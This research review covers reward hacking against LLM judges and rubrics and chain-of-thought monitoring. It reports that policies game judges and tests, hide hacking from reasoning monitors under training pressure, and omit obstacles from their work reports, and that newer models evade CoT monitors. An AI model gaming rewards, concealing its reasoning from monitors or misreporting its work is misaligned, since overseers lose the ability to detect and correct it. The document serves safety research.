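In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning judges in actual training. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large model in place of human labelers. This gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers to general instructions from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its scores on about 164,000 examples. The non-reasoning judges learned to give a score immediately. The reasoning judges learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, and then went through reinforcement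 learning that rewarded scores close to the gold judge's.

Three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters trained against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. The policies wrote no chain of thought, so the judges read only finished answers. At intervals, the gold judge scored each policy's answers to 1,000 new instructions.

Nearly all the policies eventually scored close to the maximum with the judge they were trained against. When that judge was a non-reasoning model, scores from the gold judge rose and then collapsed. Larger non-reasoning judges only delayed the collapse, and Liu and colleagues tried four strengths of KL penalty with the largest one without preventing it. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

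The table compares this outcome with how well each judge agreed with the gold judge before any policy trained against it. An agreement score of 100 is perfect, and 0 is chance level.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Gold scores during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria from the gold judge | 89.7 | Rose, then collapsed |
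| 4B, reasoning, never saw the gold judge's reasoning | 85.1 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Agreement poorly predicted what happened in training. The judge with the highest agreement still led to a collapse, and the two 4B judges differed in agreement by less than a point. Liu and colleagues measured agreement on answers that other models had already written, whereas a policy in training moves toward answers unlike those.

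Policies also did better when the judge reasoned more. They did worst with an 8B judge that wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning per answer, better with one that wrote about 200, and best with one that wrote about 980.

### What the high gold scores meant

Liu and colleagues then read the outputs of a high-scoring policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained against the 4B reasoning judge. The outputs did not do what the users had asked. The policy had learned a way of writing that led the gold judge to overrate its outputs, and used it consistently in the 100 examples the researchers inspected. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to warn it about this behavior, but it still gave high scores.

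Other judges made the same mistake. On Arena-Hard, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model, this policy scored 89.6 percent in creative writing, above Gemini 2.5, but only 39.1 percent on the harder technical prompts. Another Llama policy, trained against a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8 percent in creative writing and 86.2 percent on the technical prompts. OpenAI's o3, a much stronger model, scored 92.4 and 86.8 percent. The Llama policy had also learned to write outputs that the judge overrated. Policies that started from Qwen models did worse, so the result depends partly on the starting model.

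A high gold score can therefore mean that the answers improved or that the policy learned to exploit a mistake the gold judge also makes. The slow rise in gold scores over the first several hundred steps may include real improvement, but the scores alone can't show how much.

Shared mistakes could also explain why imitating the gold judge's reasoning made such a difference. A judge that learns to reason like the gold judge may also learn its mistakes, so an output that fools one will often fool the other. A judge trained without that reasoning would make more mistakes that the gold judge doesn't share, so the gold judge would detect when a policy exploited them. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, training a judge to imitate the overseer more closely makes the policy's failures harder for that overseer to detect.

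### Judges that work from a checklist

Many developers now give the judge a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for each prompt. The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share marked as met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its grades did not affect training.

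Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had begun to credit and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. Because a rejection had to be unanimous, the figures are probably underestimates.

| Training judge and subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
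| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b, medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| gpt-oss-120b, science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

This is good evidence that a better judge helps. The weaker judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits, but the two judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended.

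The stronger judge is the same model that Liu and colleagues' policies fooled. The experiments used different policies, tasks and scoring methods, so their results don't contradict each other. They show that a judge that holds up in one training run may fail in another.

A judge can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. When the panel used the rubrics on the medical questions, it preferred the policy trained with the stronger judge to the original model on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without the rubrics, it preferred the original model on 78.4 percent. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

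The rubrics may be one reason. About 90 percent of their weight was on criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9 percent was on criteria that checked whether a statement was true or whether the answer avoided something undesirable. During training, answers grew longer and made more incorrect claims. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this evidence is correlational, and they ran each configuration only once.

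*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes another problem, which comes from adding up criteria. An answer that misses a critical criterion can make up the lost points on easier ones. As an invented example, suppose a rubric for work reports gives 4 points for disclosing that a test failed and 2 points each for a summary, a list of changed files and suggested next steps. A report that hides the failure but includes the other three earns 6 of 10 points, while a single sentence that admits the failure earns 4. A better judge would give the same scores, because both reports were marked correctly.

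### Predicting which mistakes a policy will exploit

A developer can test a judge on known tricks before training, but the judge's error rate doesn't show which tricks a policy will learn. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose multiplying two numbers: how often the starting policy writes a certain kind of bad answer, and how often the judge accepts it. They call the product *exposure*. With 256 answers per training step,

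$$\text{rewarded bad answers per step}=256\times\hat p\times\text{FPR},$$

where $\hat p$ is the frequency of that kind of answer and FPR is the judge's false positive rate for it. If a policy writes one kind in 4 percent of its answers and the judge accepts it 30 percent of the time, it earns about 3.1 rewards per step. Another kind that appears in 1 percent of answers and fools the judge 90 percent of the time earns only 2.3, so the formula predicts that the policy will exploit the more common kind first.

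The researchers tested this with mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and 14 kinds of answer that contained no real mathematical work. The judges had the correct answers, but several still accepted some of these empty answers on more than half of the problems. Lyu and colleagues ran 36 training runs with seven judges, including three set aside to test whether the method carried over to new judges.

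The policy came to exploit its judge in 12 of the 36 runs. Exposure correctly predicted which kind of answer the policy would exploit first in all 12, including 5 runs with judges set aside for testing. The false positive rate alone predicted this correctly in 6 runs, and the policy's starting frequency alone did so in 2. Predictions recorded before another 10 runs were correct for 9 of them.

Judges' accuracy on ordinary answers was a worse-than-chance predictor of whether a policy would exploit them (AUROC 0.379). In one pair of related judges, the policy exploited the more accurate judge (97.9 percent) in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited the less accurate judge (93.3 percent) in only one run. Larger judges were not always more reliable either. A judge with 35 billion parameters rarely or never accepted 13 of the 14 kinds of empty answer, but it accepted the remaining kind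 on 84.7 percent of problems. A specialized judge with half a billion parameters accepted no kind of empty answer on more than 0.4 percent of problems, and no policy exploited it.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training algorithm compares each answer with seven others to the same problem and adjusts for how much their rewards vary. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight answers, each accepted answer receives an advantage of $\sqrt{7(1-q)/8q}$. The judge accepts roughly 20 percent of answers on the hard problems and 64 percent on the easy ones, which gives advantages of about 1.9 and 0.7. An empty answer that fools the judge therefore has a much larger effect on training where honest answers usually fail. This supports the earlier argument that drift is more likely when honest work is a harder way to get the same score.

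Lyu and colleagues had to make the bad answers more common before training because the original policy wrote one of the 14 kinds only 19 times in 174,760 answers. Runs without the added examples showed no exploitation within 300 steps, but Liu and colleagues' policies took at least 700 steps to find weaknesses. Lyu and colleagues' method can rank known weaknesses but can't find unknown ones.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also found that the starting policy matters. They biased a rubric judge to give a bonus for a superficial feature, then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against it. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. The exploitation began sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers, probably because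 rewarding those answers also made the feature more common.

### A second judge kept out of training

Researchers can detect when the training judge's scores become unreliable by comparing them with scores from a judge that never supplies the reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much to use, graded the same answers to a separate set of questions. For the 8-billion-parameter policy on medical questions, both judges' scores rose until about step 240. Claude's score then fell from its peak of 31.2 percent, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72 percent. On science questions, Claude's score had fallen about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

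The researchers point out that a constant bias in either judge could not produce this pattern, because it would shift that judge's whole curve up or down without making one curve fall as the other rose. They acknowledge that the held-out judge's errors might change as the policy changes. This happened in Liu and colleagues' experiment, where the gold judge's scores rose while the answers got worse. Diverging scores therefore give the developer good reason to suspect a problem, but if both judges' scores rise, the policy may be exploiting a mistake that both make.

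The developer can also use the held-out judge to decide when to stop training. In the medical run, keeping the version from around step 240 would have avoided the later decline. Choosing among 30 saved versions optimizes against the held-out judge far less than training on its scores would.

Using several judges from different companies should make shared mistakes less likely, and Mahmoud and colleagues chose their panel for this reason. Its members agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other, but the researchers could not rule out mistakes that the panel shared with the training judges. Liu and colleagues discovered their problem by reading the outputs, which took no special expertise because the outputs plainly failed to do the task. Reading outputs would be less effective against the plausible arguments that misled Wen and colleagues' readers.

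Some warning signs don't require a second judge. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric visible, then measured the probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. This probability closely tracked the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of them. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compares early and late outputs in the training logs. In their six runs with exploitation, its estimate of when the exploitation began was within 16 steps in five runs and 82 steps late in the sixth. Simpler monitors that looked at each step separately missed the exploitation in three of the six. Because all of these runs contained exploitation, the results don't show how often the agent raises false alarms.

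### A judge that changes with the policy

*Rubric Dropout* takes its name from a simple way to vary what the judge rewards, which is to ignore a random selection of the rubric's criteria at each training step. Suppose each criterion drops out with probability $f$. Let $w_k$ be its weight and $\delta_k$ the amount by which an answer beats the average of its rivals on it. The answer's lead $u$ over its rivals then has

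$$\mathbb{E}[u]=(1-f)\,u_{\text{full}},\qquad \mathrm{Var}[u]=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2,$$

where $u_{\text{full}}$ is its lead on the whole rubric. If half the criteria drop out, an answer that leads by 4 points on a single criterion has a variance of 4, while one that leads by 1 point on each of four criteria has a variance of 1. The average reward still favors both equally, but the signal for the one-criterion answer is noisier, which may slow training toward it. The researchers offer this as an intuition and not an established mechanism.

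In the 8-billion-parameter runs, ignoring about half the criteria raised the held-out judge's average score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 percent on medical questions and from 50.4 to 57.4 percent on science questions. Peak scores hardly changed. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 when all the criteria were used, so the method slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated good drafts from bad ones made the medical result slightly worse than using the original rubric.

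Dropout varies the reward without correcting any of the judge's mistakes. Correcting them one at a time may not help much. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the kind of answer that a policy had exploited first. Another kind took its place both times, only 10 steps later than the original in one run and 20 in the other.

A more ambitious approach retrains the judge or revises its criteria throughout training. In *J-Zero* (2026), a judge that adapts to the policy at each round improved from 92.61 to 93.95 percent on a standard test of judging. In both Liu's and Lyu's experiments, however, accuracy on such fixed tests poorly predicted how well a judge would hold up in training. *HarnessRL* (2026) tests revisions more directly. When a policy appears to exploit a criterion, the system accepts a revision only if it lowers the score of the answers that prompted it, and the model call that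 proposes a revision can't also approve it. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubrics before training.

Liu and colleagues recommend updating judges during training but did not test this, and Gao and colleagues only calculated the benefit of refitting a reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that updating the judge reduces the problem of policies producing answers that the judge can't assess reliably. It also warns that the policy and judge may settle into a less visible form of reward hacking, and that judges often don't become reliable when trained only on signals the model generates itself, without human preference data.

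## What happens when the overseer grades the reasoning itself?

The policies in Liu and colleagues' experiment wrote no chain of thought, so the judges could read only the answers. Having an overseer score the chain of thought as well might catch problems that the answer hides, but it also rewards the policy for writing reasoning that the overseer likes.

### Why written reasoning is revealing

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives two reasons why reasoning can reveal more than a final message. Developers normally reward a reasoning model for its answer and leave the reasoning ungraded, so the model can write anything there without penalty and isn't rewarded for pleasing a reader. Training also favors reasoning that leads to high-scoring answers, so the text tends to contain steps that helped produce the answer.

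A *monitor* is a model that reads another model's records and predicts something about its behavior, such as whether it cheated on a test. *Monitorability* is how well a monitor can do this. In almost every setting OpenAI tested, monitors did substantially better when they could read the model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and answers.

The reasoning is still an incomplete record. In Anthropic tests from April 2025, described in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Zaman and Srivastava later found that a hint can influence the written steps even when the model never mentions it, so some of the reasoning that left out the hint may have been more informative than these figures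 suggest.

The formula for the best policy gives a reason to worry about grading this text. Let $z$ be the reasoning and $o$ the output, and treat the two as one long message. If the reward depends only on the output, training multiplies the probability of each message by a factor that depends only on $o$, so

$$\pi^*(z\mid o)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid o).$$

Training then changes how often each output appears, but the mix of reasoning that accompanies a given output stays the same. If the reward also includes a monitor's approval of the reasoning, $m(z)$, the result is

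$$\pi^*(z\mid o)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid o)\,e^{m(z)/\beta}.$$

Reasoning that the monitor likes now becomes more common with every output, including the outputs the monitor is supposed to catch.

In an invented example, a coding policy starts out solving a task properly in 5 percent of attempts. In 20 percent it cheats to pass the tests and its reasoning reveals this, in 1 percent it cheats without mentioning it, and in the rest it fails. Passing earns 1 point. At $\beta=0.1$, training on the tests alone produces 77 percent revealed cheating, 4 percent unmentioned cheating and 19 percent proper solutions. If a monitor deducts a point for revealed cheating, training instead produces 83 percent proper solutions and 17 percent unmentioned cheating. This removes most of the cheating, but the monitor can't detect the rest. If the task is harder and the policy starts out solving it properly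 only 0.1 percent of the time, the same deduction leads to about 90 percent unmentioned cheating, because both earn the same score and the policy starts out ten times as likely to cheat without mentioning it as to solve the task properly.

According to Zhou and Tao's (2026) summary in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that strong pressure from a monitor of the reasoning can remove the visible signs of reward hacking without stopping it. Later work by Kaufmann and colleagues classifies rewards on the reasoning and on the outcome as aligned, orthogonal or in conflict. It finds that conflicting rewards can preserve unwanted behavior while suppressing discussion of it.

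### How much a reader can learn from the reasoning

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, derive a limit on what any monitor can gain from reading the reasoning. They use four quantities:

- $X$ is the prompt.
- $Z$ is the chain of thought.
- $O$ is the output, such as a program.
- $Y$ is the property of the output that the monitor wants to predict, such as whether the program cheats.

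They compare two ideal monitors, one that reads only the prompt and one that also reads the reasoning. The gain, $\delta$, is the difference between their accuracies, and it satisfies

$$0\;\le\;\delta\;\le\;\sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z\mid X)}.$$

The quantity $I(Y;Z\mid X)$ is the *conditional mutual information* between the property and the reasoning. It measures how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the property for someone who already has the prompt. If it is zero, even an ideal monitor gains nothing from the reasoning.

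The proof of the limit starts with an ideal monitor, which always guesses the most probable value of $Y$, so its accuracy equals that value's probability. Reading the reasoning can't raise this accuracy by more than the total change in the probabilities of $Y$. Pinsker's inequality bounds that total change by the square root of twice the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the old ones. The average of this divergence is the mutual information, and an average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average, so the average gain in accuracy is at most the square root of twice the mutual information.

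Suppose a policy cheats on half of its attempts, and its reasoning points to the right verdict 60 percent of the time. The mutual information is then about 0.02, which limits the gain to 20 percentage points. The actual gain is 10 points, from 50 to 60 percent. The formula therefore gives only an upper limit, but it shows that a better monitor can't make up for uninformative reasoning.

Reasoning can also be informative about the output without helping the monitor. Anwar and colleagues show that the information it conveys about the output, $I(O;Z\mid X)$, has two parts. One is $I(Y;Z\mid X)$, which concerns the property of interest, and the other has no bearing on that property. A coding agent's reasoning might reveal which library its program will use and how it will name the variables, but not whether the program will cheat. Some researchers have argued that models are easier to monitor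 on tasks they can't do without writing out their reasoning. The split only partly supports this, because such reasoning must be informative about the output but not necessarily about cheating.

Real monitors also fall short of the ideal one, and Anwar and colleagues identify two sources of error. The *information gap* measures how badly the monitor predicts the output from the reasoning, as when it misreads a plan and expects the wrong program. The *elicitation error* measures how badly it would judge the property even if it had the output, as when it predicts the program exactly but doesn't recognize it as cheating. The shortfall in accuracy is at most the square root of twice the sum of these two errors.

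A developer can shrink the information gap by training the monitor on samples from the policy, or remove it by using the policy as its own monitor. Neither step helps if the monitor can't recognize cheating. Such a monitor needs more capacity, more time to think or clearer instructions. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation errors to dominate for current models, which have little ability to hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

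### Training with and without a monitor's approval

Anwar and colleagues then trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on three tasks whose rewards had known flaws. In the Python task, the reward checked a program against two tests visible to the policy, while a third, hidden test helped show whether the program was a general solution. In the mathematics task, the reward accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. In the translation task, the policy translated mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and the reward checked only that the result compiled. In each task, the policy could *hack* the reward by passing its check without doing the task.

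To make the hacks easier to find, the researchers fine-tuned the Python policy on a few examples of hacking and put hints in the mathematics prompts. These experiments therefore don't show how often a policy would find such flaws unaided. The researchers ran each experiment three times, with different random seeds. The monitor, another 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, read the prompt and the reasoning and decided whether the policy was hacking.

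When the task reward was the only reward, the monitor did not affect training. The monitor's accuracy still fell sharply on the mathematics and Lean tasks, and so did the mutual information between reasoning and output. Reasoning can therefore become less informative even if nobody grades it.

Part of this fall may reflect more frequent hacking rather than a change in how the policy reasons. Suppose a monitor catches 30 percent of hacks and clears 95 percent of honest answers. If hacks grow from 10 to 90 percent of answers, the monitor's accuracy falls from 88.5 to 36.5 percent, even though it judges each kind of answer as well as before. Mutual information also falls if the policy's outputs become more alike, because the reasoning has less uncertainty to resolve. But Anwar and colleagues read some of the responses and found reasoning that gave no sign of the hack that followed, so more frequent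 hacking may not explain the whole fall.

According to the formula, rewarding only outputs doesn't change the reasoning that accompanies a given output. But the formula describes an ideal policy, and real training adjusts one set of parameters that produces both the reasoning and the output. OpenAI suggests several ways this could reduce monitorability. Length limits encourage models to reason less, models may avoid lines of reasoning that tend to end in low-scoring answers, and random variation in training may make the text drift. Zhou and Tao cite work by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, who found that supervising only outputs can make reasoning less revealing on other tasks.

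When Anwar and colleagues added a reward for reasoning that the monitor judged free of hacking, the monitor's accuracy fell further on all three tasks. On the Python task, the policy hacked less for about 400 steps, so someone who stopped the experiment early would have concluded that grading the reasoning worked. The policy then went back to hacking, which the monitor now missed. On the other two tasks, hacking still grew, but more slowly than with the task reward alone.

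### A reward for informative reasoning

The researchers also tried rewarding reasoning for being informative about the output, whatever the output was. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses, each with its own reasoning $z_k$ and output. The reward for response $i$ is based on

$$\hat I_i=\log\pi(o_i\mid z_i,x)-\log\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16}\pi(o_i\mid z_k,x).$$

The first term is the log probability of the output after the reasoning that produced it. The second is the log of the output's average probability over all 16 pieces of reasoning. If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.05 after each of the other 15, the difference is about 2.1. If it has a probability of 0.8 after all 16, the difference is zero, because its own reasoning contains nothing specific to that output. The researchers also divide by the output's length and cap the reward. The calculation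 doesn't require labels for good or bad behavior or a monitor's verdict.

Adding this reward to the other two kept the monitor's accuracy high. The Python policy stopped hacking during training, and the mathematics policy never started. On the Lean task, the policy hacked less but didn't stop. Mutual information there was only weakly related to the monitor's accuracy, so more informative reasoning was not necessarily easier to monitor.

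GPT-5.4-mini also graded the final policies' reasoning from 0 to 4 on *legibility* (how easily a person could follow it) and *coverage* (how completely it explained the output). Legibility was at least 3.9 in every case. The table gives the coverage scores.

| Reward | Python | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and informative reasoning | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

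Adding the monitor's reward raised coverage on two tasks, even though the monitor became less accurate on both. A developer who checked only whether the reasoning looked clear and complete could therefore have missed the drop in accuracy.

A policy might earn the reward for informative reasoning by writing its answer into the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues tested this on a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, with difficult science questions. When they told the model in its prompt that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, the share of responses whose reasoning contained the answer at least twice rose from 4 to 55 percent. A judge found explicit attempts to game the reward in only 0.9 percent of responses. The estimated mutual information was 26 percent higher than with the ordinary prompt, but the researchers report no meaningful difference. Copying the answer has limited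 benefit because an answer that is equally predictable from the other responses' reasoning earns nothing.

### Restoring reasoning that training has damaged

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, October 2026), a follow-up, examines whether the same reward can repair a finished model. The reward now concentrates on the least informative reasoning, so the policy can't score well by improving text that was already clear. A new constraint also limits how far the policy's outputs can differ from the original model's, given the same reasoning. This discourages the policy from giving its reasoning private meanings, a form of language drift that an ordinary fluency check would miss.

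One experiment began with gpt-oss-120b, which the researchers had trained to reason more briefly. Shorter reasoning costs less but can leave out steps that a monitor needs. On science questions, the model's monitorability score, which combines coverage and legibility, fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The repair training recovered 56 percent of this loss and kept 80 percent of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, which the repair training did not include, it recovered only 24 percent of the loss and kept 73 percent of the reduction.

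The harder test started from a Python policy that had learned to hack while being monitored. The monitor in the table was fixed and read only the reasoning.

| Policy | Programs that hack | Programs that pass all tests | Hacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Informative-reasoning reward only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward and constraint | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

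The constraint made the policy much more useful. Without it, about two-thirds of programs failed even the visible tests, and the monitor raised false alarms on a fifth of the programs that didn't hack. With it, undetected hacks fell from 85 to 17 percent of all programs. Most of that drop came from the policy hacking less often; the monitor still missed more than 60 percent of the remaining hacks. Anwar and colleagues distinguish *replacement*, where the policy changes its behavior, from *revelation*, where it behaves as before but its reasoning shows what it is doing.

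These repairs don't guarantee that a model will stay monitorable, and the researchers acknowledge that no training objective can ensure that a model won't learn to manipulate its reasoning. Leaving the monitor out of the reward at least avoids training the policy against that monitor.

### The same low score with very different behavior

Zhou and Tao found that when a developer trains against a monitor, the monitor's score can be nearly useless for telling whether the training worked, although it is the natural measure to check. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Python problems with one visible test and penalized responses that a monitor gave a high score. Their monitors measured how early in its reasoning the policy had settled on its final answer, not whether a reader approved of the text, because the easiest hack in this task is available from the start.

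Zhou and Tao trained three policies with each of two versions of the monitor, changing only the random seed. All six ended with a median score of zero. With the first version, the share of final programs that hacked was 0.16, 0.88 and 0.94. With the second, it was 0.09, 0.13 and 0.93. Someone who saw only the median scores could not have told the policies that hacked occasionally from those that hacked almost every time. Average scores didn't help either, because with the second version, the policy that hacked most had the lowest average.

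In a test before training, both versions distinguished hacks from other responses, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.73. As with the judges of final answers, performance on a fixed set of responses poorly predicted what would happen once a policy trained against the monitor. Zhou and Tao could tell the policies apart only by running the policies' programs on hidden tests.

Six runs in one environment can show that a low score can occur alongside heavy hacking, but not how often it does. The researchers also used a very weak KL penalty, which makes hacking more likely. A low score may be less ambiguous if the monitor looks for hacking directly rather than for early commitment to an answer.

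### Reasoning that OpenAI graded by accident

OpenAI has a policy against grading the chain of thought (CoT) when it trains reasoning models. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that the company had accidentally done so. A new automated system had found the problem in training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.3 mini, GPT-5.4 mini, and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. The company found "no clear reductions in CoT monitorability" but said it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

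Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* is an assessment by outside researchers of a draft OpenAI shared with them. According to the review, the graders were language models whose scores helped set the reward, and they could see the reasoning as well as the output. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used a grader that could see the reasoning on 1.5 percent of *trajectories*, the complete records of the model's attempts at training tasks.

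A grader that can see the reasoning doesn't necessarily put pressure on it. If the grader ignores the reasoning, its scores don't depend on $z$, and the formula predicts no change in the reasoning that goes with each output. OpenAI therefore compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not. They disagreed about as often as two graders that couldn't see the reasoning and whose instructions differed slightly.

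OpenAI also tracked its monitorability score over the affected parts of training and found it fairly constant. As a check, it retrained GPT-5.4 Instant, which did not change the score, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately applied pressure to reasoning to see how much would change it. All but one of these experiments exposed more samples to pressure than the training of any affected model had, and various amounts of pressure did not change the properties OpenAI measured.

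Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. The reviewer estimated that the evidence removed 80 percent of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about effects too small or too specific for these tests to detect.

Two graders with different instructions might easily disagree 3 percent of the time, so the comparison couldn't rule out that the reasoning changed 1 percent of scores. Even 1 percent could matter because frontier training is so large. Redwood guesses that GPT-5.4 Thinking's training might have involved ten trillion tokens. If 1.5 percent of them came from affected trajectories and the reasoning influenced 1 percent of those scores, the pressure would be equivalent to training on 1.5 billion tokens with fully graded reasoning. Redwood thinks it's plausible that this is more than in almost any published study of how quickly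 such training damages monitorability. OpenAI doesn't disclose the real scale, which is commercially sensitive.

The review also describes a change that the monitorability score would miss. Suppose the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1 percent of affected trajectories, and the grader marked it down only then. (The review puts this at 1.5 in 10,000 of all trajectories, but its own figures give 1.5 in 100,000.) The model could learn to stop mentioning the desire without changing the rest of its reasoning. A monitor might still catch the model if it tried to do something harmful, because its reasoning would still reveal its actions, but researchers would have lost evidence about its goals. Redwood thinks the chance of this kind of suppression is perhaps 3 percent. Anwar and colleagues' theory wouldn't settle the question, because it covers only properties of the output.

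OpenAI's deliberate experiments tested other properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. Redwood finds the experiments convincing for those properties but points out that rare mentions of bad goals might respond to pressure at a different rate. Redwood asked OpenAI to run similar experiments on such mentions.

Another criticism is that OpenAI still supports several claims with evidence it doesn't share, though it revised its post to answer Redwood's most important questions. The reviewer finds the case reasonable for readers who trust the company, but not at all convincing for those who suspect it reports selectively.

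Anthropic has made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8 percent of chains of thought to the reward during Claude Mythos's training. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed a smaller number of Opus 4.6's chains of thought near the end of its training. Redwood also lists a miscommunication about the exposure of Opus 4's chains of thought.

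Redwood nevertheless warns against focusing too much on accidental grading. Developers sometimes train new models to imitate the outputs of older ones, which could pass on damaged reasoning. Rewards for outputs can also affect reasoning. Either could matter more than a grader that had access to 1.5 percent of trajectories.

### Developers' practice and reported monitorability in late 2026

OpenAI still aims not to grade reasoning during reinforcement learning. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) state the aim more narrowly, as avoiding "strong optimization pressure" applied directly to the reasoning. They also promise that OpenAI will report monitorability in its system cards for frontier reasoning models as long as it relies on this kind of monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by November the company was evaluating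 monitorability during training as well as before deployment.

The early measurements were encouraging. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that monitorability had changed little over two frontier training runs, though it rose in the first steps. But monitors did very badly on one test, which measured whether a model's reasoning revealed that it was telling users what they wanted to hear. In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported on an OpenAI study in which models almost always failed to steer their own chain of thought.

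Such scores can also mislead. One of OpenAI's tests showed monitorability falling late in a training run, but Guan and colleagues later traced the fall to random noise. The model had mostly stopped the behavior the monitor was looking for, so there was almost nothing to detect.

OpenAI does take seriously a decline in the monitorability of later models. According to its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card, which describes the decrease as "substantial". The evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests that instructed it to, and OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety and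 security restrictions overall.

OpenAI's overview doesn't give a cause for the decline, so it isn't evidence that grading the reasoning was responsible. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a dispute about OpenAI's use of looped Transformers, which pass text through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation without writing out any reasoning. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of advanced AI, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

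The trend continued in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitors of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. Both GPT-6.2 models were also more likely to leave obstacles they had encountered out of their reports on their work. The quoted passage gives no reason, so this alone doesn't establish report drift.

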